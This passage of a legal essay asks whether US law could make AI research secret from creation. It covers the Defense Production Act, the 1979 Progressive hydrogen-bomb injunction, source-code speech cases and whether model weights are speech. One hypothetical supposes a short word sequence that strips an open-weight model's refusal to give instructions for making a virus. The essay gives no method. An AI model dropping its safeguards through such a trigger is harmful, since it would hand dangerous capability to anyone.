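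Title I is much more coercive. As Rozenshtein explains, it lets the President do three things:

- move government orders to the front of a company's queue;
- require a company to accept and perform a contract;
- allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted access to the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms and was not trying to make its research secret.

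Mark and Scher argue that the Defense Production Act cannot support a secrecy scheme because Congress wrote it to secure supplies. Priority orders get the government more of something, or get it sooner. The rule against hoarding covers scarce materials, which might include advanced chips, but model weights are not scarce because they can be copied at will. (The same is true of a training method.) The power to collect information does not include a power to stop its release. Mark and Scher also think the Act is meant for acute needs, and that using it to head off future dangers from AI may stretch it too far. They don't call this use of the Act hopeless, since nobody had challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it, but they consider the risk of losing a lawsuit too high.

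Rozenshtein reads the allocation power more broadly. In the dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, he thinks the breadth of the power's language "arguably tilts in the government's direction". A determined administration might make the same argument about research, and allocate a laboratory's services on condition that it publish nothing. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so a court would have little precedent to guide it. Forbidding a company to describe a discovery would also go much further than changing the terms on which it sells an existing product.

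The government might also try to combine the Act with ordinary classification. If the President could make a laboratory accept a classified research contract, the laboratory would produce the results for the government, and officials could classify them. Some agencies believe they can force a company to accept a contract for something it does not normally make. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, whom Rozenshtein cites, finds no clear statement of that power in the Act. By default, the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for an item or service it does not supply. Even a successful order would cover only the new work, not methods the company already had or anything outsiders discovered.

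The Act also has to be renewed. Congress extended most of it only until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump invoked part of the Act on October 22 to support oil production, so at least the powers he used were apparently still available. Nuclear secrecy has a firmer basis because the definition of Restricted Data does not expire.

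### Why courts would look to Congress

The major questions doctrine is the main legal obstacle to extending an old statute to cover AI research. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly gave it that power, not just that a phrase in the statute could be read broadly.

Mark and Scher explain it through *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency used those words to push coal plants either to produce less electricity or to subsidize cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that the agency needed "clear congressional authorization" for a plan that could restructure the energy market, and that it had none. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to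 stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency that claimed the Defense Production Act let it impose secrecy would now have to persuade a judge who owed its interpretation no deference.

AI research would almost certainly count as a major question. Mark and Scher point out that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and a rule on who may publish AI research would affect universities as well as companies. Officials could still use powers that Congress has clearly granted, such as protecting bomb designs under the Atomic Energy Act or issuing a secrecy order on a patent application. But the doctrine would stop them from treating a law about something else as permission to classify AI methods.

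The government's best reply is that the doctrine should not apply to national security. In a 2025 concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had not applied it in national security or foreign policy cases, where Congress often means to give the President broad discretion. A secrecy rule aimed at China would fit that description fairly well. But the Court has since struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein cites that decision as a recent use of the doctrine. An administration that counted on a security exception would be taking a serious risk.

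Congress could remove this risk without listing every forbidden technique. Mark and Scher think the statute would only need to make clear that an agency has the authority to classify AI research. A vaguer instruction to protect the country from dangerous AI would probably lead to another lawsuit over what Congress meant.

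## What did the 1979 Progressive case decide, and what did it leave open?

The Atomic Energy Act is fairly clear about nuclear data, but it could still be unconstitutional. The government has tested the born-secret reading of the Act in court only once, against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted a little over six months, until the government dropped the case after a Madison newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ever decided whether the ban was lawful.

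### Morland's research

The magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked Morland in 1978 to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons program. Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, had taken five science courses in college and had no security clearance. Morland (2005) later told a law school audience that he wanted to promote disarmament, thought the article would do no harm, and expected the First Amendment to protect him. He also hoped to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. The editors promised to fight any censorship up to the Supreme Court, and to publish anyway if they lost.

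Morland spent six months reading, interviewing scientists and taking unclassified tours of the factories that made the bomb's parts. He got into six of the seven factories on a travel allowance of $500. He also compared drawings from two encyclopedias. One of the drawings accompanied an article by Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb.

Not all of this was strictly public information. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where one of the factories stood, told Morland what he had heard about the bomb from people who worked there. A Manhattan Project veteran looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and made a remark that gave Morland the idea he was missing. Neither man gave him a secret document, but both may have told him more than the government wanted disclosed.

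In October 1978 Representative Ronald Dellums of California sent the Energy Department a list of questions about an expected shortage of plutonium for weapons. Three weeks later officials replied that the questions themselves contained Restricted Data. Morland told this story near the start of his article, which Knoll, Morland and colleagues (1979) eventually printed unchanged. He argued that secrecy kept ordinary people out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that the best way to show this was to reveal the biggest secret.

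### From manuscript to courtroom

Day sent drafts to several outside readers. One of them passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his students to work out the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish. When the editors refused, he gave the draft to the Energy Department.

The editors then sent the article to the department themselves on February 27 and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department's director of classification and an assistant secretary decided that a significant part of it was Restricted Data. (Under today's rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that decision.) Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined and said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government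 sued on March 8.

The only federal judge in Madison withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order. Knoll and colleagues complained that he had not even read the manuscript. The next day James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned editors at four large newspapers to calm them and stop anyone else from printing the article. When one editor asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article itself, Schlesinger replied, "Both. Either would be sufficient," according to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by four Argonne National Laboratory scientists who had helped the defense.

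The press was not eager to help The Progressive at first. On March 11 the New York Times considered an enforced delay of a week or two tolerable for a monthly magazine. By March 25 it had decided that the government had failed to prove its case.

Morland and the editors refused security clearances because they would have had to promise not to publish what they learned. Their lawyers accepted clearances and could read the secret filings, but could not discuss them with their clients. In secret briefs, the two sides narrowed the dispute to three concepts in the article. Morland learned what they were only in September, after the government had dropped the case. Any law that makes private ideas secret is likely to cause this problem, because the government can't openly say what a writer must leave out without revealing it.

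### Why Warren granted the injunction

The main hearing took place on March 26. The government wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that would hold until a full trial. To get one, it had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Judge Warren also had to consider the public interest and the possible harm to each side. He relied on sworn written statements and heard no witnesses. He considered appointing a panel of experts but thought it would only produce more opinions on both sides.

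He first had to decide whether the article contained anything that could still be secret. The government claimed that some of its contents had never appeared in print, and that public facts could become secret once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Suppose ten library books each contain one fact about a weapon, among thousands of irrelevant facts and some wrong ones. A writer who picks out the right ten and explains how they fit together may reveal something that a reader would not find in any one of the books.

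Warren relied mainly on the first claim. He judged some concepts in the article vital to the bomb and could not find them in public sources. He was also impressed that Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. But Warren gave the second claim some weight too, because an author needs skill to recognize which facts matter and to guess well where facts are missing. His example was G. I. Taylor, a physicist who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few of the magazine's readers could have done.

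The example shows why compiling public facts is an awkward problem for a secrecy law. Taylor's result was valuable and not obvious, but another good physicist with the same photograph could have found it. If the government can classify the result, it can classify what a clever person concludes from a magazine. Warren did not have to rule that it can, because he found that some of Morland's concepts were new. No court in the case decided whether an article made entirely from public facts can be Restricted Data.

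Next he considered how much the article would help a foreign country. He thought it might save a medium-sized country some time by steering it away from dead ends, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their work on chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year. He also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American one. That is weaker evidence than he seems to have thought, because few countries could have afforded such a bomb, and DeVolpi and colleagues argued that ordinary atomic bombs were already more than destructive enough for most small countries.

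#### "Reason to believe"

Warren then held that printing something in a magazine counts as communicating it under the Act, and that the defendants met the Act's test for outsiders because they had "reason to believe" their article would injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

He explained the second finding very briefly, saying he was convinced after reading the file that not all the data were publicly available in the same way. This is somewhat relevant to whether the article could do harm, but says little about what Morland and his editors had reason to think.

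The record contained better evidence. Energy Department officials had told the editors on March 1 and 2 that publication would help other countries, and Morland conceded in the article that it was "conceivable" that the information would help India, Israel, Pakistan or South Africa. But the statute requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used in one of the forbidden ways, and "conceivable" falls well short of that. And if a government warning is enough to give a writer "reason to believe", officials can create this element of the crime themselves by issuing one.

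#### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

The First Amendment might protect the article even if it broke the statute. American courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional, but in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court mentioned a narrow exception for wartime, when a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. The United States was not at war in March 1979, but Warren reasoned that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers and that a nuclear war could start without warning. He concluded that publishing the technical details of the hydrogen bomb was analogous to publishing troop movements.

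This seems to me the weakest step in his reasoning.

The comparison between Morland's article and a troopship's sailing date fits the size of the possible harm much better than its speed. An enemy submarine can act on a sailing date within days, but DeVolpi and colleagues estimated that a country starting from the article would still have needed a multibillion-dollar program.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw three differences:

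- the Vietnam study was history, covering events three to twenty years old;
- the government had shown little danger from it except embarrassment;
- no specific statute had been involved, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited this disclosure.

He somewhat understated the strength of the government's 1971 case. Justice Potter Stewart thought that publishing the Pentagon Papers would probably harm the national interest, but voted to allow it because he could not say that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable.

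Warren called the statute the most vital difference, but he also held that he could have issued the injunction without it, because he thought the article met Stewart's test. It is therefore hard to know how much his decision depended on the statute. Because he also found that this article was dangerous, he never had to decide whether Congress can ban publication simply because information fits a definition. His ruling would offer little support for a born-secret AI law whose definition covered harmless discoveries along with dangerous ones.

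#### Which mistake would be worse?

Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but that a later court could correct the mistake. He wrote that wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Judge Warren was right that nobody can take back a published secret, but he said much less about how likely publication was to lead to nuclear annihilation. He had found that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, which is a much smaller harm. If a judge asks only which mistake would be worse, even a tiny chance of nuclear war will justify almost any ban on publication.

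Warren was plainly uncomfortable with the result. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. He adjourned and invited both sides to try mediation before a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a settlement, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The magazine refused. Knoll and colleagues wrote that the nation's founders had not put a mediation process into the Bill of Rights. Warren granted the injunction, and his formal findings are dated March 28.

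### The defense's case

The magazine's lawyers argued that the Act was too vague for people to tell what it prohibited, and overbroad because it prohibited a great deal of protected speech. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'*, a column published three days before the hearing, that on the government's theory it did not have to show that anyone had classified, leaked or taken the information.

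The lawyers also argued that a law this broad let officials choose whom to sue. They counted more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts that had already stated one or more of the three disputed concepts, and the government had sued over none of them. Warren rejected the vagueness and overbreadth arguments in one sentence, which covered only the Act's application to this case. He did not discuss how the Act would apply to a student or to an article about power stations.

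The argument that the information was already public grew much stronger after the injunction. In May 1979, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the editors, found a report on the 1956 nuclear tests on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. The report, UCRL-4725, came from a weapons laboratory, and officials had declassified it by mistake. Morland recalled that it had no drawings or explanations but contained cryptic references to design concepts and test results. The government replied that a reader would need Morland's article to make sense of the report.

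This reply had some merit, since a cryptic report doesn't teach much to a reader who can't interpret it. But a foreign weapons scientist, the reader who mattered, would have needed less help than most. On June 15 Warren refused to lift the injunction, reasoning that a mistaken declassification had not put the report in the public domain. That may be a sensible rule for officials who handle secrets, but it does not settle whether a foreign government had already copied the report. The defendants could not examine Warren's reasoning because he issued the opinion in secret, and they were still waiting to read it that autumn.

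Morland had also made mistakes. According to Knoll and colleagues, the government eventually admitted that two of the three concepts were already public, and said Morland had gotten the third wrong. Morland later accepted that he had made other errors too, and he published a full page of corrections a month after the article appeared. These errors made it harder to argue that the article would lead directly to a foreign bomb, though a partly wrong account can still help a reader work out the correct design.

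The lawsuit probably made the article more useful to a foreign government. In public statements to the court, officials confirmed that Morland's description was essentially correct, though incomplete. DeVolpi and colleagues complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, because nobody outside the program could have known from public information that the description was correct. The Energy Department classified their letter, and the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied the government and printed it. DeVolpi and colleagues believed the article had essentially no value to another country without official confirmation. That may be too strong, but a country choosing among several possible designs would surely like to know which one the American government had sued to protect.

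### The Hansen letter

The higher courts refused to speed up the appeal, so a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit in Chicago did not hear it until September 13. By then the government was making a new argument, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The Chicago Tribune, a mainstream newspaper, found this argument particularly disturbing because so many public questions depend on technical disputes.

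Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ended the case before the panel could rule. He collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified would win. In August he wrote a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to newspapers. The letter set out his own design and asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

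The Energy Department classified the letter, and on September 15 the government obtained an order forbidding the *Daily Californian* to print it. The *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed it in full the next day. On September 17 the Justice Department announced that it would drop both cases because the *Press Connection* had published Restricted Data.

Hansen had not seen Morland's article, and Morland thought Hansen's letter contained obvious errors. But Hansen had used the report UCRL-4725, which he knew from the Chicago Sun-Times. The newspapers had the report because the American Civil Liberties Union's researcher had looked for evidence for the *Progressive* case. Hansen also wrote partly because the case worried him. Without the lawsuit, the report might have stayed on its shelf, and he might never have written the letter.

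The court of appeals lifted the injunction on September 28, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into possible violations of the Act and the court orders, but announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone, so no court had to decide whether printing the article or the letter was a crime.

### Did the law work?

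On the government's account, the injunction worked. It kept the article from the public for more than six months, and the government dropped the case only after someone else had revealed the secret. Anthony Lewis, a New York Times columnist, accepted that the restraint had worked in this sense, but was alarmed by it. He called it "a dangerous precedent" that other administrations and courts could use. DeVolpi and colleagues likewise thought the Hansen letter had let the government withdraw with its born-secret reading of the Act intact.

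Even on this account, the law was easy to evade. An injunction works best against a known publisher who waits for the court, as *The Progressive* did, but works badly once several newspapers have copies and one is willing to risk prosecution.

Knoll and colleagues believed they would have won on appeal and the government withdrew to avoid losing. They cited newspaper reports that most of the Justice Department lawyers on the case had urged Attorney General Griffin Bell to drop it. DeVolpi and his co-authors also thought the government's position had become untenable. Both groups had taken the magazine's side. In March, however, Warren had written that many in the press feared the appeals courts would agree with him.

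The magazine probably would have won if the judges had ruled in September. The government had conceded that two of the three concepts were public and the third was wrong, so it could hardly show that the article would do direct, immediate and irreparable harm. But the judges could have lifted the injunction for that reason alone, without deciding whether Congress may make a private person's idea secret from birth, and the Act might have stayed as it was.

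The magazine's lawyers asked the court to rule on the Act itself even though the government had withdrawn. They argued that the same thing could happen to another publisher, and that the government could avoid review each time, either by dropping its case or because the publisher ran out of money. *The Progressive* described the cost of the case as an almost catastrophic strain, while at least twelve Justice Department lawyers had signed the government's briefs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit did not rule on the Act, and its decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of a caption and the word "Dismissed".

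Morland never got his test case, and he was still objecting to the rule in a 2005 essay, also called "Born Secret". Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on the case and considered the idea of information "classified at birth", but Congress did not change that part of the Act.

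## Would a born-secret law for AI survive a First Amendment challenge?

A born-secret law for AI that copied the nuclear rule would probably fail if the government used it to stop a researcher from publishing a paper. A narrower law might survive, especially if it covered only model weights or required officials to prove in court that each discovery they wanted to keep secret was dangerous. No court appears to have ruled on such a law for AI, so a judge would reason mostly from cases about newspapers, encryption software and aid to terrorist groups.

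Suppose Congress declared that "all data concerning" methods that substantially cut the cost of training frontier AI are secret from creation, and someone then discovered a rule for ordering training texts that reduces the computing needed by a third. A judge would first want to know whether that person had written a paper, released a program or published a finished model.

### Papers, source code and weights

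A research paper is the easy case, because American courts have long treated scientific writing as protected speech. The government disputed this late in the *Progressive* case, but no court ruled on the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research, and think company research would probably be protected too, though perhaps less strongly. It is doubtful that the protection would be weaker. Courts do give less protection to "commercial speech", but that mainly means advertising, and a paper on training methods is not an advertisement just because a company's employee wrote it.

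Source code is a harder case because it is both a text that people read and a tool. Programmers write it in a language such as C or Python, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered whether the First Amendment protects source code.

The first case concerned Daniel Bernstein, who as a doctoral student at Berkeley devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, and later in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed an export license for all three, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned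 that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to explain ideas, but thought most people wanted encryption code in order to encrypt their messages.

Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit issued a brief order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, announcing that a majority of its active judges had voted to rehear the case and withdrawing the panel's opinion. EFF, a digital rights group, said the court had granted a request from the government, whereas Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case. The larger panel never issued a ruling. Lawyers can still borrow Fletcher's reasoning, but a withdrawn opinion is not a precedent even in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California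 and therefore most of the leading American AI laboratories.

A second case set a firmer precedent on a narrower question. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said the electronic version would need a license if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they decide how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh protected speech. The government had just amended its rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the new ones were valid.

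The government's best precedent is *Universal v Corley*, which the Second Circuit, in New York, decided in 2001. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs, and film studios had won an injunction against it. The judges agreed that code can be speech, just as a recipe is speech even though the cook needs an oven. But unlike a recipe, which somebody must read and follow, a program can do its work at the click of a mouse for a person who understands none of it. The court called the injunction content-neutral because it was justified by what DeCSS did to DVDs, not by what the code communicated to programmers. The judges compared it to a ban on skeleton keys, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had a slogan on them. They therefore upheld the injunction under an easier test, which required the government to show a substantial interest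 unrelated to suppressing expression and to avoid burdening much more speech than necessary.

A secrecy law for training methods would be hard to fit into this reasoning. Its purpose would be to stop people from learning how a method works, whereas the film studios' injunction did not depend on whether anyone could learn from DeCSS. If Congress banned the program but not the paper describing the method, the ban might count as content-neutral, but a competent engineer could rebuild the program from the paper. If Congress banned both, its target would plainly be the idea. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher similarly distinguished controls on encryption products from efforts to stop "the flow of scientific ideas", and thought the latter struck at the heart of the First Amendment.

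#### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. Engineers write, read, discuss and teach training algorithms as text. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one, and they serve as instructions to a machine rather than a person. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect.

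Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Fletcher expressed no opinion in a footnote on whether the First Amendment protects object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. *Corley* supports Mark and Scher better, since the Second Circuit said that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's communication with a computer as such. But that court was discussing programs that people had written, and automated training produces weights.

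There are some good arguments for treating weights as speech. Mark and Scher acknowledge the argument that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so a court cannot separate what it does from what it expresses. People can't read weights, but they can't read the file of a recorded song either, and a ban on distributing the song would obviously restrict expression. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, much as they publish data with a paper.

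The comparison with a song is limited because a song file holds one performance that somebody chose to convey, while a model can produce text that nobody chose. A court would probably give weights some protection when researchers share them for study, but still treat a ban on releasing a dangerous model as aimed at what the model does. The government's case would then be strongest for weights and weakest for methods, even though a born-secret rule would most naturally cover methods.

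### Would the law be a prior restraint?

A born-secret law for AI modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would act as a prior restraint in two ways. It would let the government ask a judge to stop a publication, as it did with *The Progressive*, and it would push cautious researchers to ask for declassification before they published, which is in effect a licensing system. A law that only punished people after they published would not ordinarily be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher point out that a secrecy label alone does not restrain anyone. The Pentagon Papers were classified when the New York Times obtained them, but the restraint began only when the government went to court.

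The Supreme Court's hostility to such restraints goes back to *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Officials used it against Jay Near, whose paper had accused Minneapolis authorities of tolerating a gangster. The Court struck the law down, holding that the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent restraints before publication. Anyone a newspaper defamed could still sue for libel afterwards. The same opinion contains the exception for troopship sailings and another for actual obstruction of military recruiting.

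The Pentagon Papers test is less settled than people often assume. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion took three short paragraphs to hold that the government carries a heavy burden and had not met it. The well-known wording comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who, joined only by Justice Byron White, would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Judge Fletcher later quoted this as the standard.

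Justice William Brennan went further. He thought the First Amendment ruled out any restraint based on guesses, such as the government's repeated claims that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. The government would have to prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship already at sea. Brennan applied this standard even to a temporary order that gave judges time to consider the case.

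### What Congress could add

The best argument for an AI secrecy statute is that in 1971 the government had no statute authorizing the injunctions it sought. The Nixon administration relied on the President's inherent powers over defense and foreign affairs, and several justices stressed the lack of authority from Congress. White agreed that some of the documents would do substantial damage, but would not allow an injunction without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law for civil suits of this kind, courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had considered giving the executive such powers and declined to do so.

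The three dissenters in the Pentagon Papers case would have continued to delay publication even without a statute. With White, Stewart and Marshall, six of the nine justices either favored a restraint or left some room for one that Congress had authorized. Only Hugo Black and William Douglas rejected all restraints on the press. An AI law could supply the missing authorization, with findings about the danger, a definition of the secrets and an explicit power to seek an injunction.

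White also noted that Congress already authorizes some orders against speech. Labor and trade regulators can order companies to stop making certain statements, and a copyright owner can stop a newspaper from printing the owner's work. He thought these orders quite different from a ban on publishing information about the affairs of government. But a government lawyer could answer that a training method is not information about the government, and that an AI laboratory is not a newspaper. Brennan had a good reply to the copyright comparison. Copyright protects an author's words but leaves everyone free to repeat the ideas, and in 1971 the government wanted to suppress the ideas. It would be doing the same under an AI secrecy law.

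A statute would let the government ask for an injunction, but a judge would still have to decide whether the First Amendment allows one. The amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", so Congress cannot exempt itself from it. White also wanted the authorization to be "appropriately limited", and "all data" on a broad subject is not a limited category. Congress's findings would probably persuade a judge to take the dangers of AI seriously in general, but they would not show that a particular paper was dangerous.

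### Proving harm from one method

The ordering rule shows how hard that would be. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues estimate, the field as a whole makes the same one-third saving in a little over four months. Publishing the professor's paper might therefore give a foreign laboratory about four months of ordinary algorithmic progress, if the rule worked as well on its models and the laboratory had not already found something similar.

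The paper would injure the United States only if the laboratory also obtained enough chips, trained a model and found that the savings made the model capable of something dangerous. Somebody would then have to misuse the model or lose control of it. The harm would be irreparable, but it would be very hard to call it direct or immediate, and nobody could say that it would "surely" follow.

The government might reply that the harm adds up. One paper saves a rival four months, but ten such papers might save it several years. This is a reasonable argument for controlling research, and it may be the main reason anyone wants a born-secret rule instead of occasional lawsuits. But Stewart and Brennan both looked for damage from the particular documents in front of them, so a judge who followed them would have to allow each of the ten papers to be published.

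The government might also reply that when the stakes are this high, even a small probability is enough. Brennan came closest to accepting this when he imagined information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust" in peacetime, but he still wanted proof that publication would do so. Mark and Scher, who are very worried about AI, found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one. They also wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government's evidence may be better now, since in June 2026 officials thought some finished models dangerous enough to restrict. Such evidence helps show what a model can do, but a judge would still want to know how much one training method contributed.

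Some discoveries might meet the test. Suppose thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model that can give instructions for making a lethal virus but reliably refuses to, and a researcher finds a short sequence of words that removes the refusal on any laptop. Publishing the sequence would give anyone with the materials and laboratory skills the last thing they needed to make the virus. The sequence is much more like a troopship's sailing date than the ordering rule is. A government that could prove these facts might well get an injunction, but a law written for such cases wouldn't need to make every training method secret.

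### Punishment after publication

The government could avoid much of this by prosecuting people after they publish instead of seeking injunctions. Justice White came close to recommending this in the Pentagon Papers case. He wrote that the government could fail to justify a prior restraint and still win a criminal conviction, and he pointed to statutes that the newspapers might have broken. One of them, section 798 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly publish classified information about codes and communications intelligence.

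White's example is narrower than a born-secret law. Section 798 protects classified information about governments' ciphers and code-breaking, but does not make it a crime for a mathematician to publish a new cipher of her own. A born-secret AI law would punish people for publishing their own ideas, and section 798 does not directly support that.

Prosecution also comes too late to protect the secret. Mark and Scher explain that officials often handle leaks informally because a prosecution may confirm or reveal more classified information. When prosecutors do act, they tend to use the espionage laws rather than the Atomic Energy Act. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of passing documents to an Israeli agent, with espionage, although some of the documents contained Restricted Data. The threat of prison would still deter many researchers, which is presumably its main purpose.

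#### Strict scrutiny

A criminal law that bans speech based on its subject is content-based, so a court would normally apply strict scrutiny. The government would need a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Protecting the country from catastrophic weapons or a hostile state's military advantage would almost certainly be compelling. Mark and Scher stress that tailoring need not be perfect, as the Supreme Court said in 2015 when it upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

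Even so, the government would have trouble showing that a born-secret rule is narrowly tailored. The rule would cover many harmless or modest findings, and it could not stop researchers in London or Beijing from publishing the same ones. Congress could also reduce the danger in ways that restrict speech less. Mark and Scher themselves propose one, a licensing system for training and releasing powerful models. A professor's lawyer could argue that the government should regulate the few companies able to build such models before it restricts what everyone who studies them can publish.

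Two Supreme Court decisions would help the government. The first is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), on a federal ban on giving "material support" to foreign terrorist organizations. An American group wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court upheld the ban even for this training, accepting the government's view that it could free up a terrorist group's other resources and make the group seem more legitimate. Mark and Scher note that the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. *Holder* therefore allows the government to act on less certain dangers than Stewart's test does.

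Mark and Scher use *Holder* mainly to defend controls on releasing models, and the case supports a ban on publishing research much less strongly. The Court emphasized that the material-support law covered only help coordinated with a listed group or given under its direction, and that Americans could still say and write what they liked on their own. A law against knowingly teaching AI training methods to a listed foreign military laboratory would be fairly close to the one in *Holder*. But a professor who posts a paper for everyone is not working with any such laboratory, even if its engineers read the paper.

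The second is *TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025. The Court unanimously upheld a law that banned the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about how China might use American users' data, and judges would probably give similar weight to Congress's predictions about AI. But the Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and it applied the easier test for content-neutral laws because the concern about data had nothing to do with what anyone said on the app. Congress could not make that argument for a law that forbids people to describe a training method.

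#### Vagueness and fair notice

A criminal law must also tell people what it forbids. If it is too vague, people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, and officials can choose whom to prosecute. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act's broad phrase "national defense" against this objection. The Court relied on the Act's requirement of intent or "reason to believe", which is much like the one the Atomic Energy Act sets for outsiders. An AI law would need a similar requirement to survive the same objection.

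That requirement would help less with AI than with bombs. A physicist who calculates how to compress plutonium knows she is working on a weapon, but an AI researcher often can't know how important her method is when she writes it down. The ordering rule might work on a small model and fail on a large one, or the other way round, and she might not have enough computers to find out. To apply a phrase such as "materially advance toward ASI", from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, she would have to predict how her field will develop.

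A researcher might discover something that a laboratory already knows and keeps secret. The government couldn't warn her by publishing a list of secret methods, because a useful list would reveal them. If an official called to tell her that her method was secret, she would have notice, but she would also learn that the method was probably good. The government confirmed much of Morland's article in the same way when it sued *The Progressive*. A court would be reluctant to convict her for anything she published before the call.

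The government would do better against a defendant whose work was clearly covered. Judges often reject a vagueness claim from someone whose own conduct plainly falls within the law, even if the law is unclear in other cases, as the Court did in *Holder*. A laboratory director who published a frontier training method after a written warning would therefore have a weak vagueness defense, but could still make the rest of the First Amendment argument.

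### One discovery in three forms

Suppose three people find the ordering rule independently. A professor writes a paper about it, an engineer at an AI company describes it in an internal memo, and a volunteer programmer puts working code for it on a public website.

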